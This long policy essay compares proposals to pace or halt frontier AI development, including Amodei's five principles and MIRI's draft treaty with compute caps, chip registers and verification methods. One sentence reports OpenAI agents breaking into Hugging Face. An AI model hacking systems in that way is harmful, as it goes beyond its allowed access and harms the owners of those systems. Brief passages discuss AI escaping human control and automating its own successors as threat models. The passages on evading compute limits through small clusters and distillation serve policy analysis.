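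Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates how much time these measures would gain, using a model from Lifland's organisation, the AI Futures Project, of how AI might automate its own development. In the median run, a wait of 60 to 90 days delays full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. This generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. A 14-day wait delays them by about two and four weeks respectively. The six-week training delay gains only two or three days, mostly because Anthropic's other research carries on, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this gain.

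These figures are very uncertain, and they come from people who would prefer a pause. Still, two months is far short of the year or two that Amodei says could greatly reduce the risk. Either the agency would have to extend the waiting period a lot, or most of the delay would have to come from the fifth principle, which Amodei has said the least about.

Lifland would rather limit the computing power that companies may use for AI research. Such a cap is easier to specify than a capability threshold, since regulators could act without first judging how dangerous a model is. Amodei prefers thresholds, which would let companies advance as long as their safety work kept up.

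Others think the speed limit covers too much. In *Iron Makes Iron*, Ball agrees that companies should never let AI control the development of its successors without real human oversight. But people have long used AI to help them build better AI, and Ball fears that rules against this would hold back medicine and economic growth. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues list steps for the government to take now, such as making automated research more visible to officials, but they would begin pacing only if that research passed a threshold of severe risk. Companies would then have incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. They are not sure that even pacing of this kind would do more good than harm, because governments might implement it badly.

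### Who should set the pace

David Karpf, who studies media and politics at George Washington University, argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that the AI industry cannot regulate itself. He believes that Amodei is sincere but still does not want him in charge. Amodei compares his evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that the government requires banks to have supervisors and backs the requirement with the threat of heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. If Anthropic paid them as well as its own engineers, they would depend on the company, and if they earned a fifth as much, they would sooner or later apply for a job there. Karpf thinks the arrangement would be less like bank supervision than like Enron's relationship with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that was supposed to audit it.

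Some of this was already unfair in September, when Amodei was calling on governments to require evaluators at every frontier company. In November he wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution, and that safety rules should be mandatory, as they are for aircraft and drugs. He has also changed his position on state laws. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would have let a federal law override state laws on the safety functions it covered. Amodei now wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and he does not want compliance with it to protect companies from lawsuits.

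The question about pay is harder to answer. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* describes a draft law that is based on the June framework and that Anthropic has been lobbying for. Companies could pay their own evaluators as long as this did not affect the evaluators' independence. The government could block a release only if the model risked causing a billion dollars of damage or killing or injuring more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would first have to convince a federal judge. Amodei's November outline is stricter because it would also let the government stop training and internal use.

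Anthropic's record is probably the best evidence for Karpf's view. The company once promised not to go ahead with models it could not make safe. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recounts how, earlier in 2026, it dropped that promise for cases where a competitor had gone ahead first, arguing that holding back alone would not make the world safer. That may well be true, but it means a voluntary commitment lasts only until the company changes its mind. The same is true of the delay to its next model. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see the day training begins, and that the company alone decides when it is ready. Meanwhile, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 ten days before its shares began trading.

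Some people suspect that Amodei wants to slow the race because Anthropic is winning it. Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The New Indian Express answers with the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries generally acquire regulation for their own benefit. Whether Anthropic would benefit depends on the rule. It already has evaluators and writes risk assessments, so a law that required them would mostly add to its rivals' costs. A waiting period would restrict the company with the best model at least as much as anyone else. And in its prospectus, where false statements carry legal risk, Anthropic warned investors that safety measures could reduce its revenue and slow it relative to competitors. I would not infer much from its share price, which rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines, because a stock index was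 adding the company that day.

### Whether the measures match the danger

Mowshowitz supports most of the five principles but thinks they are far too weak for the risk that Amodei himself describes. Amodei, who had estimated a 10 to 25% chance of catastrophe, now writes that the right choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it, and that he treats an unsolved problem as though competent management and moderate caution would take care of it.

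Mowshowitz also doubts that the individual measures constrain companies much. A company could write a risk assessment that satisfied the law and revealed very little. The major companies already test their models before release, but a bad result does not oblige them to do anything. Even the embedded evaluators have less access than Amodei promised, because companies want to protect their trade secrets.

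One reply is that the second principle would provide enforcement, since the government could block a model that failed its tests. Lifland expects officials to make contested judgements because the science of risk assessment is primitive, but still prefers this to letting companies weigh the public's risks against their own profits. The government would first need a law granting it this power. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 votes it needs in the Senate. Overriding a Trump veto would take 67 votes there and 290 in the House of Representatives. Voters are less of an obstacle, since four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if the rules slow development.

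Lifland's deeper disagreement with Amodei is about how long alignment will take. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would require many years of slower progress, far more than the American lead over China allows. He therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China refused, American companies would resume research as slowly as they could without losing. Amodei's plan makes more sense if alignment needs a year or two of hard work on current models, and Lifland's if it needs ten.

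Amodei gives three reasons for not pausing: authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits of AI are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. The first reason would mostly no longer apply if those states paused too. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone and, if not, to defend the other two reasons on their own.

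## The case against stopping

Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop building AI if he and his colleagues ever concluded that nobody could build it safely. Nobody can yet properly test whether it can be built safely. The good that a halt would delay is easier to estimate roughly.

### People who would die waiting

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) claims that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths that AI would have prevented, and he calls those deaths "a form of murder". Amodei makes the case more gently. He believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and mentions that his father died of a disease a few years before researchers found a cure.

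Andreessen also argues that growth comes from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Since rich countries' populations are shrinking and resources are limited, he concludes that only technology can keep economies growing. A ban would presumably hurt ageing countries first, because they have fewer workers for each pensioner. Citing the economist William Nordhaus, he adds that inventors capture only about 2% of the value of their inventions. If so, a ban would hurt the public far more than AI companies. Some of this growth would happen even under a ban, because businesses could still get more out of existing models.

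Fortune (2023) replied to Andreessen's manifesto by asking whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine, and what he made of the lives that AI could end. Scher and colleagues are now calling for it, at least as a side effect of their proposal. They would exempt AI made for specific applications, such as self-driving cars, but stop the large general-purpose models that might speed up all of medical research. Answering the second question requires weighing the deaths AI could cause against those it could prevent.

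About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. Suppose that advanced AI would prevent all of these deaths. A year's delay then costs 60 million lives. A rise of 0.75 percentage points in the chance that everyone dies costs the same number on average, because 0.75% of 8 billion is 60 million. On this sum, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 points. Other assumptions give very different answers:

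| Assumption | Fall in extinction risk that would justify a year's delay |
|---|---|
| AI would prevent every death | 0.75 points |
| AI would prevent a third of deaths | 0.25 points |
| There is a 50% chance that AI would prevent every death, and otherwise it prevents none | About 0.38 points |
| AI would give each person it saves 10 more years, while extinction would cost the average person 40 | About 0.19 points |
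| AI would prevent every death, but extinction would also prevent 130 billion births (130 million a year for 1,000 years) | About 0.04 points |

Even if cures took ten years to reach everyone, a year's delay would push the whole schedule back by a year. About as many people would die because of the delay as if the cures had reached everyone at once, though those deaths would come later. The calculation also leaves out some benefits of going faster, such as less illness and perhaps fewer wars and pandemics.

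Whether a delay is justified depends heavily on its length. If the chance of extinction is 10%, eliminating that risk would justify about 13 years of delay on the first assumption in the table, so a ban lasting several decades would be too long. If you count the 130 billion future people, eliminating the same risk would justify a delay of more than 200 years.

Slowing down would also delay the benefits of AI. If AI really would prevent every death, the extra year or two that Amodei wants would mean 60 to 120 million more deaths, and the time would need to lower the risk by 0.75 to 1.5 percentage points to make up for them. His past estimate of the risk was many times higher than that, so he can easily believe that it would. But he can't use the benefits of AI as a decisive argument against every pause without explaining why the same argument doesn't rule out slowing down.

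The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the most careful version of this argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He helped make extinction from AI a serious subject, so many people were surprised that he largely favoured going ahead. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. People have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they would live about 1,400 more years. Launching it at once would then raise life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where x is the chance that it kills everyone. This is true for any x below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40, the limit would be 33%.

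The choice is rarely between now and never, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait while safety improves. In his basic model, the best delay in years is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where p is the present chance that a launch kills everyone, r is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the part in square brackets is 1 or less, the model favours launching at once. With a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight months.

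But the model overstates the harm of a short delay. Bostrom sets the death rate, m₀, at 2.5% a year, which gives people an average of 40 more years of life but implies 200 million deaths a year. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year. With a death rate of 0.75%, the same formula gives a delay of about 11 years instead of eight months. The 11-year figure is rough too, because people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age. But the gap is so large that I wouldn't rely on the model for the exact length of a pause.

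In Bostrom's more elaborate models, the best course is to move quickly until superintelligence is ready, then pause for months or a few years before deploying it. He expects safety research to go fastest during that pause because researchers could study the actual system. They would have to keep it contained while they did so. MIRI thinks governments should stop developers before they train such a system. Bostrom also points out that the old, the sick and the poor generally have more to gain from an early launch than the young and comfortable.

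In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom objects that Bostrom counts only people alive today, and mostly only their wellbeing. Bostrom says he is leaving future generations for later work. In a 2003 paper that did include them, he found that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. Haggstrom also doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of being killed by AI in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He thinks developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before building superintelligence.

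The surgery comparison fails here because a developer would be choosing for everyone, while a patient normally chooses for himself. A government that imposed a ban would also be choosing for people who are dying now. Supporters of a halt could reduce this conflict by investing heavily in other medical research. Bostrom calculates that if we knew ageing would slow by 90% within five years, waiting 50 years for superintelligence would do less harm than waiting ten years does at present death rates.

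### Who would lead instead

If careful companies obey a halt and careless ones ignore it, the world still gets advanced AI, but later and from the careless companies. Bostrom includes this in a long list of ways a pause could backfire. Work could also move underground or to less cooperative countries. If a pause exempted national security, more of the work could move to the military, where the public would see less of it and researchers would put more effort into destructive uses.

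Most people who make this argument are worried about China. In his September essay, Amodei warned that projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would take risks that American companies are carefully avoiding. Even if nothing went wrong, he wrote, those projects could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Stefan Bauschard, who writes a newsletter about AI and education, considers this danger "more asserted than demonstrated" in *The Race to What?* (2026).

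Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot stop while China continues, but he asks what a lead would consist of. An American company might release the best model in September and a Chinese company a better one in October, without changing the balance of power. A country that wants to fight with drones needs minerals, factories and trained people as well as AI. A lead matters if it lets one side do something the other cannot counter, such as attacking infrastructure in ways that defenders cannot detect. Bauschard also cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that a large American lead could itself cause a conflict. If Chinese leaders thought that American companies were close to human-level AI, they might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort while they still could.

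Bauschard also notices an inconsistency. Amodei warns that AI could escape human control, but he assumes that in China it would obey the government. If nobody can control superintelligence, it hardly matters who builds it, and China has as much reason to stop as anyone. If AI changes the world only gradually, a lead of a few months is worth little. A Chinese lead is most frightening if AI is powerful enough to win wars and still obeys its owners. That is quite possible, and Amodei seems to expect something like it, so Bauschard has found a gap in the argument but has not refuted it.

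A ban that included China would remove most of the risk of China pulling ahead, provided that the parties could detect cheating. That risk is therefore a much stronger argument against one country stopping alone, and it applies equally to one country slowing down alone. Leavy (2026) uses this argument against Amodei's proposal in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that Trump expressed the same idea as "whoever wins AI wins".

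Amodei accepts that democratic countries can slow down only by as much as they lead. If that lead is six or seven months, as ChinaTalk estimates, they can't gain the year or two he wants unless they widen it or persuade China to slow down too. Bostrom thinks the least harmful kind of pause is one in which the leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions. His reasons are that it needs no new authority and that it ends when a rival catches up, but the second also means it can't last long.

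### Who would enforce it

To stop AI development everywhere, some government or international body would need a lot of power. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, intelligence agencies would help find the world's AI chips, and inspectors would have continuous access to them. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside monitored sites. Governments would also track the thousands or tens of thousands of people with the skills to do forbidden research, partly through interviews and intelligence gathering. At first, only the United States and China would sit on the council that governed all this, so one of its two members would be an authoritarian state.

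Bostrom fears that the apparatus for enforcing a global ban could push the world towards totalitarianism. He also thinks a strictly enforced ban could become permanent by accident, because AI development would not be continuing anywhere else. The people in charge would usually not be very old or very ill, so they would have good personal reasons to wait another few decades. By then, a new group with the same reasons might have replaced them.

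Scher and colleagues concede that governments could misuse the powers to control AI infrastructure centrally, monitor training and track researchers. They suggest keeping these powers narrow, sharing control between countries and making the system more transparent. They point out that the United States already inspects nuclear facilities and restricts the publication of nuclear research. But their main reply is that the present course is more dangerous, because if a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history.

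This reply fits poorly with the rest of their case, because they think companies are not on track to align superintelligence in time, and an AI that obeys nobody would give those ten people no power. The reply works better against critics who expect companies to solve alignment, as many people who worry about a powerful enforcement agency do. People outside MIRI share the concern. According to Kumari, Sam Altman says the two major risks of AI are loss of control and too much power in the hands of one person or company. Karpf, who wants neither Amodei nor the industry in charge, calls the present race between a few unrestrained companies a recipe for the worst possible outcomes.

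A ban would give governments more power, while continued development might give more to whoever owns the best models. Someone who fears concentrated power has to compare the two, and the choice depends partly on which governments and companies they have in mind.

Slowing down would need less enforcement than a global ban, at least while it involved only a few companies. Evaluators could work inside those companies, and no one would need to search for hidden chips or watch individual researchers. But Amodei's proposed law would still let the government block a model's training or release, and officials could abuse this power by favouring one company or punishing another.

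### Dealing with harms where they happen

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think both sides exaggerate how suddenly AI will change the world. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades while people remained in control. They distinguish between inventing new AI methods, developing useful products, and adopting those products. Factory owners took decades to get the full benefit of electricity because they had to redesign their factories around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect hospitals and other institutions where mistakes are dangerous to adopt AI slowly too, which would give people time to notice problems and write rules.

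They would therefore concentrate on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. One of their examples is phishing, in which criminals trick people into revealing passwords. A request for a persuasive email looks the same to a model whether it comes from a marketer or a criminal, so email filters and web browsers are better places to stop the fraud. Restricting who may build AI, by contrast, is hard to enforce, concentrates the technology in fewer hands, and leaves everyone else poorly prepared if the restriction fails. Some of the rules Hamilton and colleagues recommended, such as extra scrutiny for applications that children use, would fit this approach.

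Scher and colleagues reply that some attacks, perhaps including those with biological weapons, are much cheaper than any defence against them. Even where defence eventually wins, as it might in cybersecurity, attackers could have dangerous AI before defenders have repaired every important system. Superintelligence might also produce new kinds of weapons. Scher and colleagues think it overwhelmingly likely that at least one such technology would be catastrophic and too hard to defend against. They don't prove this, but a single such technology could be enough for resilience to fail badly.

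Events in 2026 support parts of both views. The best models can prove famous theorems but still struggle with ordinary business tasks, so Narayanan and Kapoor seem right that a big gain in capability need not make AI equally useful at work. But slow adoption offers much less protection against AI that attacks from outside. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July could do so without hospitals or factories adopting them first.

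A ban would not remove the need for resilience, because criminals could still use existing models, including open-weight models that nobody can recall. It would give defenders time to catch up with those models. But Bostrom warns that a pause would prolong the danger from existing AI if more advanced systems could have helped to reduce it, and Amodei expects AI to be among the best tools for defending against other AI. They may be right if defenders get each new model first and use it quickly. If attackers get it at about the same time, it may help them more than it helps defenders, because attackers need to find only one weakness.

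Narayanan and Kapoor's view also counts against slowing development, because releasing new models more slowly would not by itself repair an email filter or prepare a hospital for an attack. It does not count against every part of Amodei's plan, since they favour incident reporting and greater transparency, which would help people learn which harms are occurring.

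## What an agreement would have to restrict

Narayanan and Kapoor object that restrictions on who may build AI are hard to enforce. The difficulty depends on what governments would have to restrict, and most people who want a halt have not specified this in much detail. Scher and colleagues are an exception. Their draft agreement of November 2025 has 15 articles, with many definitions and numbers, and borrows heavily from treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. The numbers are only proposals, but readers can use them to check whether the parts of the agreement fit together.

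### How the MIRI agreement would work

The United States and China would at first be the only members of the Executive Council, which would decide by consensus, so either could veto any decision. A Coalition Technical Body would keep the register of chips, review training runs and propose changes to the limits. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but could hardly sign a treaty alongside China. The draft suggests copying the arrangement under which Taiwan lets international inspectors into its nuclear facilities without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

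MIRI's earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appears on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It gave power to a council of 15 countries, which would settle most questions by majority vote. Two countries can act faster than 15, and each might find its veto reassuring, but all other countries would have less say.

The limits on training treat new and existing models differently:

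| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| New model, above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Later training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Anything between 10²² FLOP and those limits | Allowed if US and Chinese inspectors at the site both approve it in writing |
| Anything below 10²² FLOP | Allowed without permission |

Scher and colleagues use computation as a stand-in for capability, which they would rather limit directly. Without the stricter rule for existing models, companies could keep using trial and reward to improve the 50 to 100 models that developers had trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Medium-sized training runs could use only techniques on an approved list. If inspectors found an unfamiliar method in the code, it would probably mean that someone had done forbidden research.

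To stop people training in secret, governments would also have to find the chips. Monitoring would start above 16 H100-equivalents, partly because a smaller cluster would be too slow for most forbidden training. Sixteen H100s take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Large data centres could stay where they are, under private ownership, but owners of small clusters would have to move their chips to a shared facility and use them over the internet.

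Each country would have 120 days to find, register and gather its chips. Clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents would be dealt with on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, and those above 100 by day 100. Scher and colleagues expect that finding all the clusters of 16 to 100 would take until the second year, so on that estimate countries would miss the 120-day deadline for the smallest ones.

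Inspectors would track every new AI chip from the factory to a declared facility. Members could normally sell chips to each other, but not to outsiders. Members would need the council's consent to sell chipmaking equipment, even to each other, because a country might otherwise join, build factories and then leave. The council could also cap yearly production to stop anyone stockpiling chips for a quick breakout.

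The draft restricts four kinds of research:

- training methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train
- ways to spread training across many small sites
- better methods of making AI chips
- faster or more efficient chip designs

Members could not fund, teach or publish anything the technical body classed as prohibited. They could still do research for particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and climate modelling, and the technical body could approve training above 10²⁴ FLOP for some of these. The tutoring and marking tools that Hamilton and colleagues hoped for would mostly be legal, because a company could adapt an existing model using less than 10²² FLOP, which would not require approval.

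The line between general and specific research is not very clear. A cheaper way to train a medical model would often work for a chatbot too, so officials would have to decide each case. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) called the research ban one of the plan's weak points because other countries would find it hard to check.

People could keep running existing models, and the draft sets no limit on how long a model may work on a problem. This is probably the most attractive part of the proposal, but it assumes that those models cannot do much AI research. Scher and colleagues thought this was true in August 2025. A year later, in *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), one of the four people who drafted the agreement, still treated existing systems as safe enough to run, but warned that restricting human researchers would achieve far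 less if AI could do the research.

If Amodei is right that AI can increasingly build its own successors, governments would have to monitor what people do with the best models as well as how companies train new ones. A developer may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, but anyone with a copy can run it on a few.

Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to adopt all of this at once. They sketch six stages, as an illustration rather than a recommendation:

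1. The United States and China declare that they will not be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin tracking chips.
2. They open secure channels and warn each other before major training runs.
3. They negotiate the limits and test ways of checking them.
4. The agreement takes effect.
5. Countries use the time to work on alignment and the social problems of superintelligence.
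6. They build superintelligence safely.

There are no dates. This matters because a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP becomes weaker while the negotiators talk.

### Why a fixed limit gets weaker

Suppose that better methods let developers reach the same capability with g times less computation each year. After t years, a training run at a fixed limit C can do what would have taken

C × gᵗ

Suppose an agreement caps training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP, and research makes training 10 times more efficient each year. After one year, a run at the cap could match a 10²⁵ FLOP run that used the original methods, and after two years it could match a 10²⁶ FLOP run. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the largest training runs had probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP by early 2026. So at that rate, without limits on research, a company that obeyed the cap could match runs of that size in about two years.

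The figure of 10 is Anson Ho's best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026. It counts better data as well as better algorithms, and it covers training by trial and reward. Ho gives an 80% chance that the true value lies between 2 and 50, and admits that the guess might change from day to day.

Other estimates vary just as widely. Scher and colleagues use a g of 3. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a study of 231 language models in which the computation needed for initial training halved every 8.4 months, which makes g about 2.7. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* puts g at about 60.

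| g | What a run of 10²⁴ FLOP is worth after two years | Years until it is worth 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 × 10²⁴ | 6.6 |
| 3 | 9 × 10²⁴ | 4.2 |
| 10 | 10²⁶ | 2 |
| 50 | 2.5 × 10²⁷ | 1.2 |

Even at the lowest of these values, the limit weakens quickly enough to matter. DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, is almost two years old. If g has been only 2 since then, a developer could now train a model about as good without breaking the limit. In July 2026, Scher and colleagues still thought the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments implemented it immediately. They had picked 10²⁴ partly to leave a margin for better algorithms, and developers have since used up some of that margin.

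The limit on small clusters weakens at the same rate. If g is 10, then after two years a week of training on 16 H100s would achieve as much as 10²⁴ FLOP does today, and nobody would need permission to run it.

Governments could respond by continuing to lower the limits, as the agreement allows, but the limits would have to fall very fast. To hold capability steady with a g of 10, governments would have to lower the ban's threshold from 10²⁴ FLOP to 10²² within two years. Even with a g of 3, the largest cluster allowed to go unmonitored would have to shrink from 16 H100s to less than one within three years. Scher and colleagues think clusters below 100 H100s may already be quite difficult to find. They also say it would be wrong to monitor everyone's home computer, if that were even possible.

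The voting rules make the limits even harder to lower. The head of the technical body could cut a limit immediately in an emergency, but the cut would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it. If they disagreed, the old limit would return and continue to weaken, so the veto favours whichever country is less worried.

Lowering the thresholds only makes up for past progress, while the draft's research ban is meant to reduce g itself. If the ban brought g down to 1.2, a fixed limit would take about 25 years to weaken a hundredfold. The ban would have to stop most progress, including secret progress, but not all of it.

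A cap on training might slow algorithmic progress even without a research ban, because some better methods help large training runs much more than small ones. In an experiment Ho describes, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If companies could no longer keep scaling up training, they would lose some of this gain. The experiment used tiny models, though, and nobody knows how well the pattern holds at the frontier.

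Better data could keep g high anyway. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the larger model's training computation. Under the MIRI agreement, today's best models would stay in use, so smaller models could still learn from them. A small model that copies a large one will not necessarily surpass it, so distillation would probably do more to help others catch up with today's best models than to produce better ones.

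An older proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), does not include a research ban. Like the MIRI draft, it would prohibit anything above 10²⁴ FLOP, and it would regulate anything above 10²¹. Miotti expected both limits to need lowering, so governments would review them in Geneva at least once a year. They would also negotiate a new agency to enforce the treaty. The ban would cover possessing and using models above the cap, so it would take existing systems away from people, which the MIRI draft avoids.

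If that treaty had taken effect at the end of 2023, governments would by now have needed to lower the cap to about 4 × 10²² FLOP with a g of 3, or to 10²¹ with a g of 10. Two years after Miotti, Scher and colleagues also proposed a starting cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. Their cap is looser in practice, because the same amount of compute produced more capability in 2025 than in 2023.

### Chips and costs since 2023

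In 2023 Hamilton and colleagues thought the small number of chip suppliers would help to enforce a ban, and that cheap, undetectable training would undermine it. The supply of chips is still very concentrated. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors for these chips, and ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Two or three companies dominate the production of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. Inspectors could plausibly watch all the factories that make the main processors, since Scher guesses there are only about three in the world.

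China's own supply chain is the main exception, and it is still small. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, and expects the ratio to fall to 11 in 2028. By then Nvidia should also get about nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that even if Huawei made a hundred times as many AI chips by 2027, it would not reach half of Nvidia's output.

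Huawei's factories would be a manageable problem for an agreement that included China, since China would have to open them to inspectors. They are a bigger problem for anyone hoping to impose a halt on China from outside, because the United States can press TSMC and ASML to refuse customers but has much less power over chips that China makes for itself. That power will shrink further as Huawei's output grows.

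The claim that training is cheap is no longer true of frontier models, though it has become more accurate in another way. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, from November 2026, reports that the cost of training frontier models is rising 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, the $100 million that OpenAI reportedly spent on GPT-4 would become about $4 billion in three years. This is an extrapolation, because companies rarely publish the cost of a training run. Few private funds could match Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure, which Epoch AI puts at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, including the cost of running models for customers.

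Matching an old model gets cheaper, however, because both methods and chips improve. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much chip performance as the year before. Combined with a g of 3, the cost of matching a $100 million model would fall to about $1.1 million in three years, and with a g of 10, to about $30,000. These are rough estimates, but they suggest a ban might become harder to enforce over time, because if the frontier stopped moving, people who ignored the ban could catch up with it for less money every year.

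The MIRI limit is also far below the frontier, so breaking it would be cheap from the start. A hundred H100s, which would have cost about $3 million in 2025, could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 117 days. Many private funds could afford this cost, as Hamilton and colleagues feared.

Whether anyone would notice depends mostly on the size of the data centre. The largest one that Epoch AI knows of, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes one of the largest in China, a site in Inner Mongolia with the capacity of about 81,000. The site cost an estimated $6.4 billion and has 170 megawatts of power for its computers, and Epoch AI expects it to reach the capacity of about 141,000 H100s by early 2028. Epoch AI worked out its size partly from satellite images, without visiting it, so nobody could hide a site like that for long.

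But inspectors who find a data centre still won't know what its chips are doing. On the assumptions that Scher and colleagues use for H100s, Colossus 2 could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 11 minutes, and Horinger could do it in hours. Inspectors would need some way to check what the chips are running.

Smaller sites are harder to find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate data centres with around 10,000 H100s, but are unsure about those with 1,000. A cluster of 1,000 would reach the limit in 12 days but would need more than three years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, so a secret project could not easily match the largest runs of early 2026 with present methods. If methods became a hundred times as efficient, the same cluster could train an equivalent model in 12 days. Hamilton and colleagues' worry about invisible training was premature for frontier models in 2023, but better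 algorithms could justify it.

### What governments could not take back

A research ban can stop new papers, but people will still know what is in the old ones. Scher and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people may be critical to frontier development, while millions or tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. Some published research would directly help people cheat. Barnett points out that frontier companies and smaller groups keep publishing better ways to train a model across scattered computers. Someone could use these methods to combine several clusters, each small enough to avoid monitoring. The agreement forbids this, but inspectors would still have to detect it.

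Open-weight models are even harder to control. The files for a top open model take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and thousands of people may have copies. Scher and colleagues therefore accept that people will keep using these models and try only to prevent heavy retraining.

Their limits do not quite achieve this. A group could legally own sixteen H100s, worth $500,000, without being monitored. Those chips would need two years to train a forbidden new model, but only about 73 days to pass the 10²³ limit for retraining an existing one. Scher and colleagues mention that governments might lower the cluster limit to eight, but that would extend the 73 days to only about 146.

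Companies can also make the problem worse before any agreement begins, because each time one releases the weights of a stronger model, it permanently raises the level of AI that a ban would leave in circulation. Barnett classes the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. Keeping such a model private would not fully solve the problem either, because training normally produces many copies on many chips, and nobody yet knows how to prove to a rival country that every copy has been deleted.

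Governments could recover some of the chips already sold, but certainly not all. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, where official sales records may not show them. Legal sales add to the problem. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that if the United States exported three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

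The number of chips to find is also growing quickly. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. On that trend, roughly 60% of all AI computing power ever sold was sold in the past year, and waiting another year would multiply the total by about 2.5. AI chips usually stay in service for only a few years, so if governments tracked all new production, the hidden stock would gradually lose its value. Until then, 16 hidden chips would be enough to keep retraining the models people have already downloaded.

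## Whether cheating could be detected and answered

An agreement could probably survive some hidden chips, but it would be much less likely to survive a secret project that overtook everyone who had stopped, or a strong suspicion that one existed. So each government would want its own evidence that the others were complying, and would want it early enough to respond if they were not.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe how the United States and China might check each other's compliance. They assume the cheater is a government willing to spend billions of dollars on a forbidden project and billions more on hiding it. No single method would stop such a government, so they combine several to make cheating far harder, for example by making a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long. The times below are their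 rough estimates, from late 2024, of how long it would take before governments could use each method.

| Method | What it detects or prevents | Time to get ready | What outsiders learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of chips and their owners | Chips that vanish between factory and data centre | Under a year | Who has how many chips, and where |
| Satellite images | Large buildings and power lines | Under a year | Little that spies cannot already see |
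| Inspection of declared sites | Missing, extra or swapped chips | Under a year for visits, under two for guarded perimeters | The site's layout and equipment |
| Chips that report their own location | Chips that have moved | 2–4 years | Each chip's rough location |
| Slow links between groups of chips | Large training runs | Under a year | The wiring, but no code |
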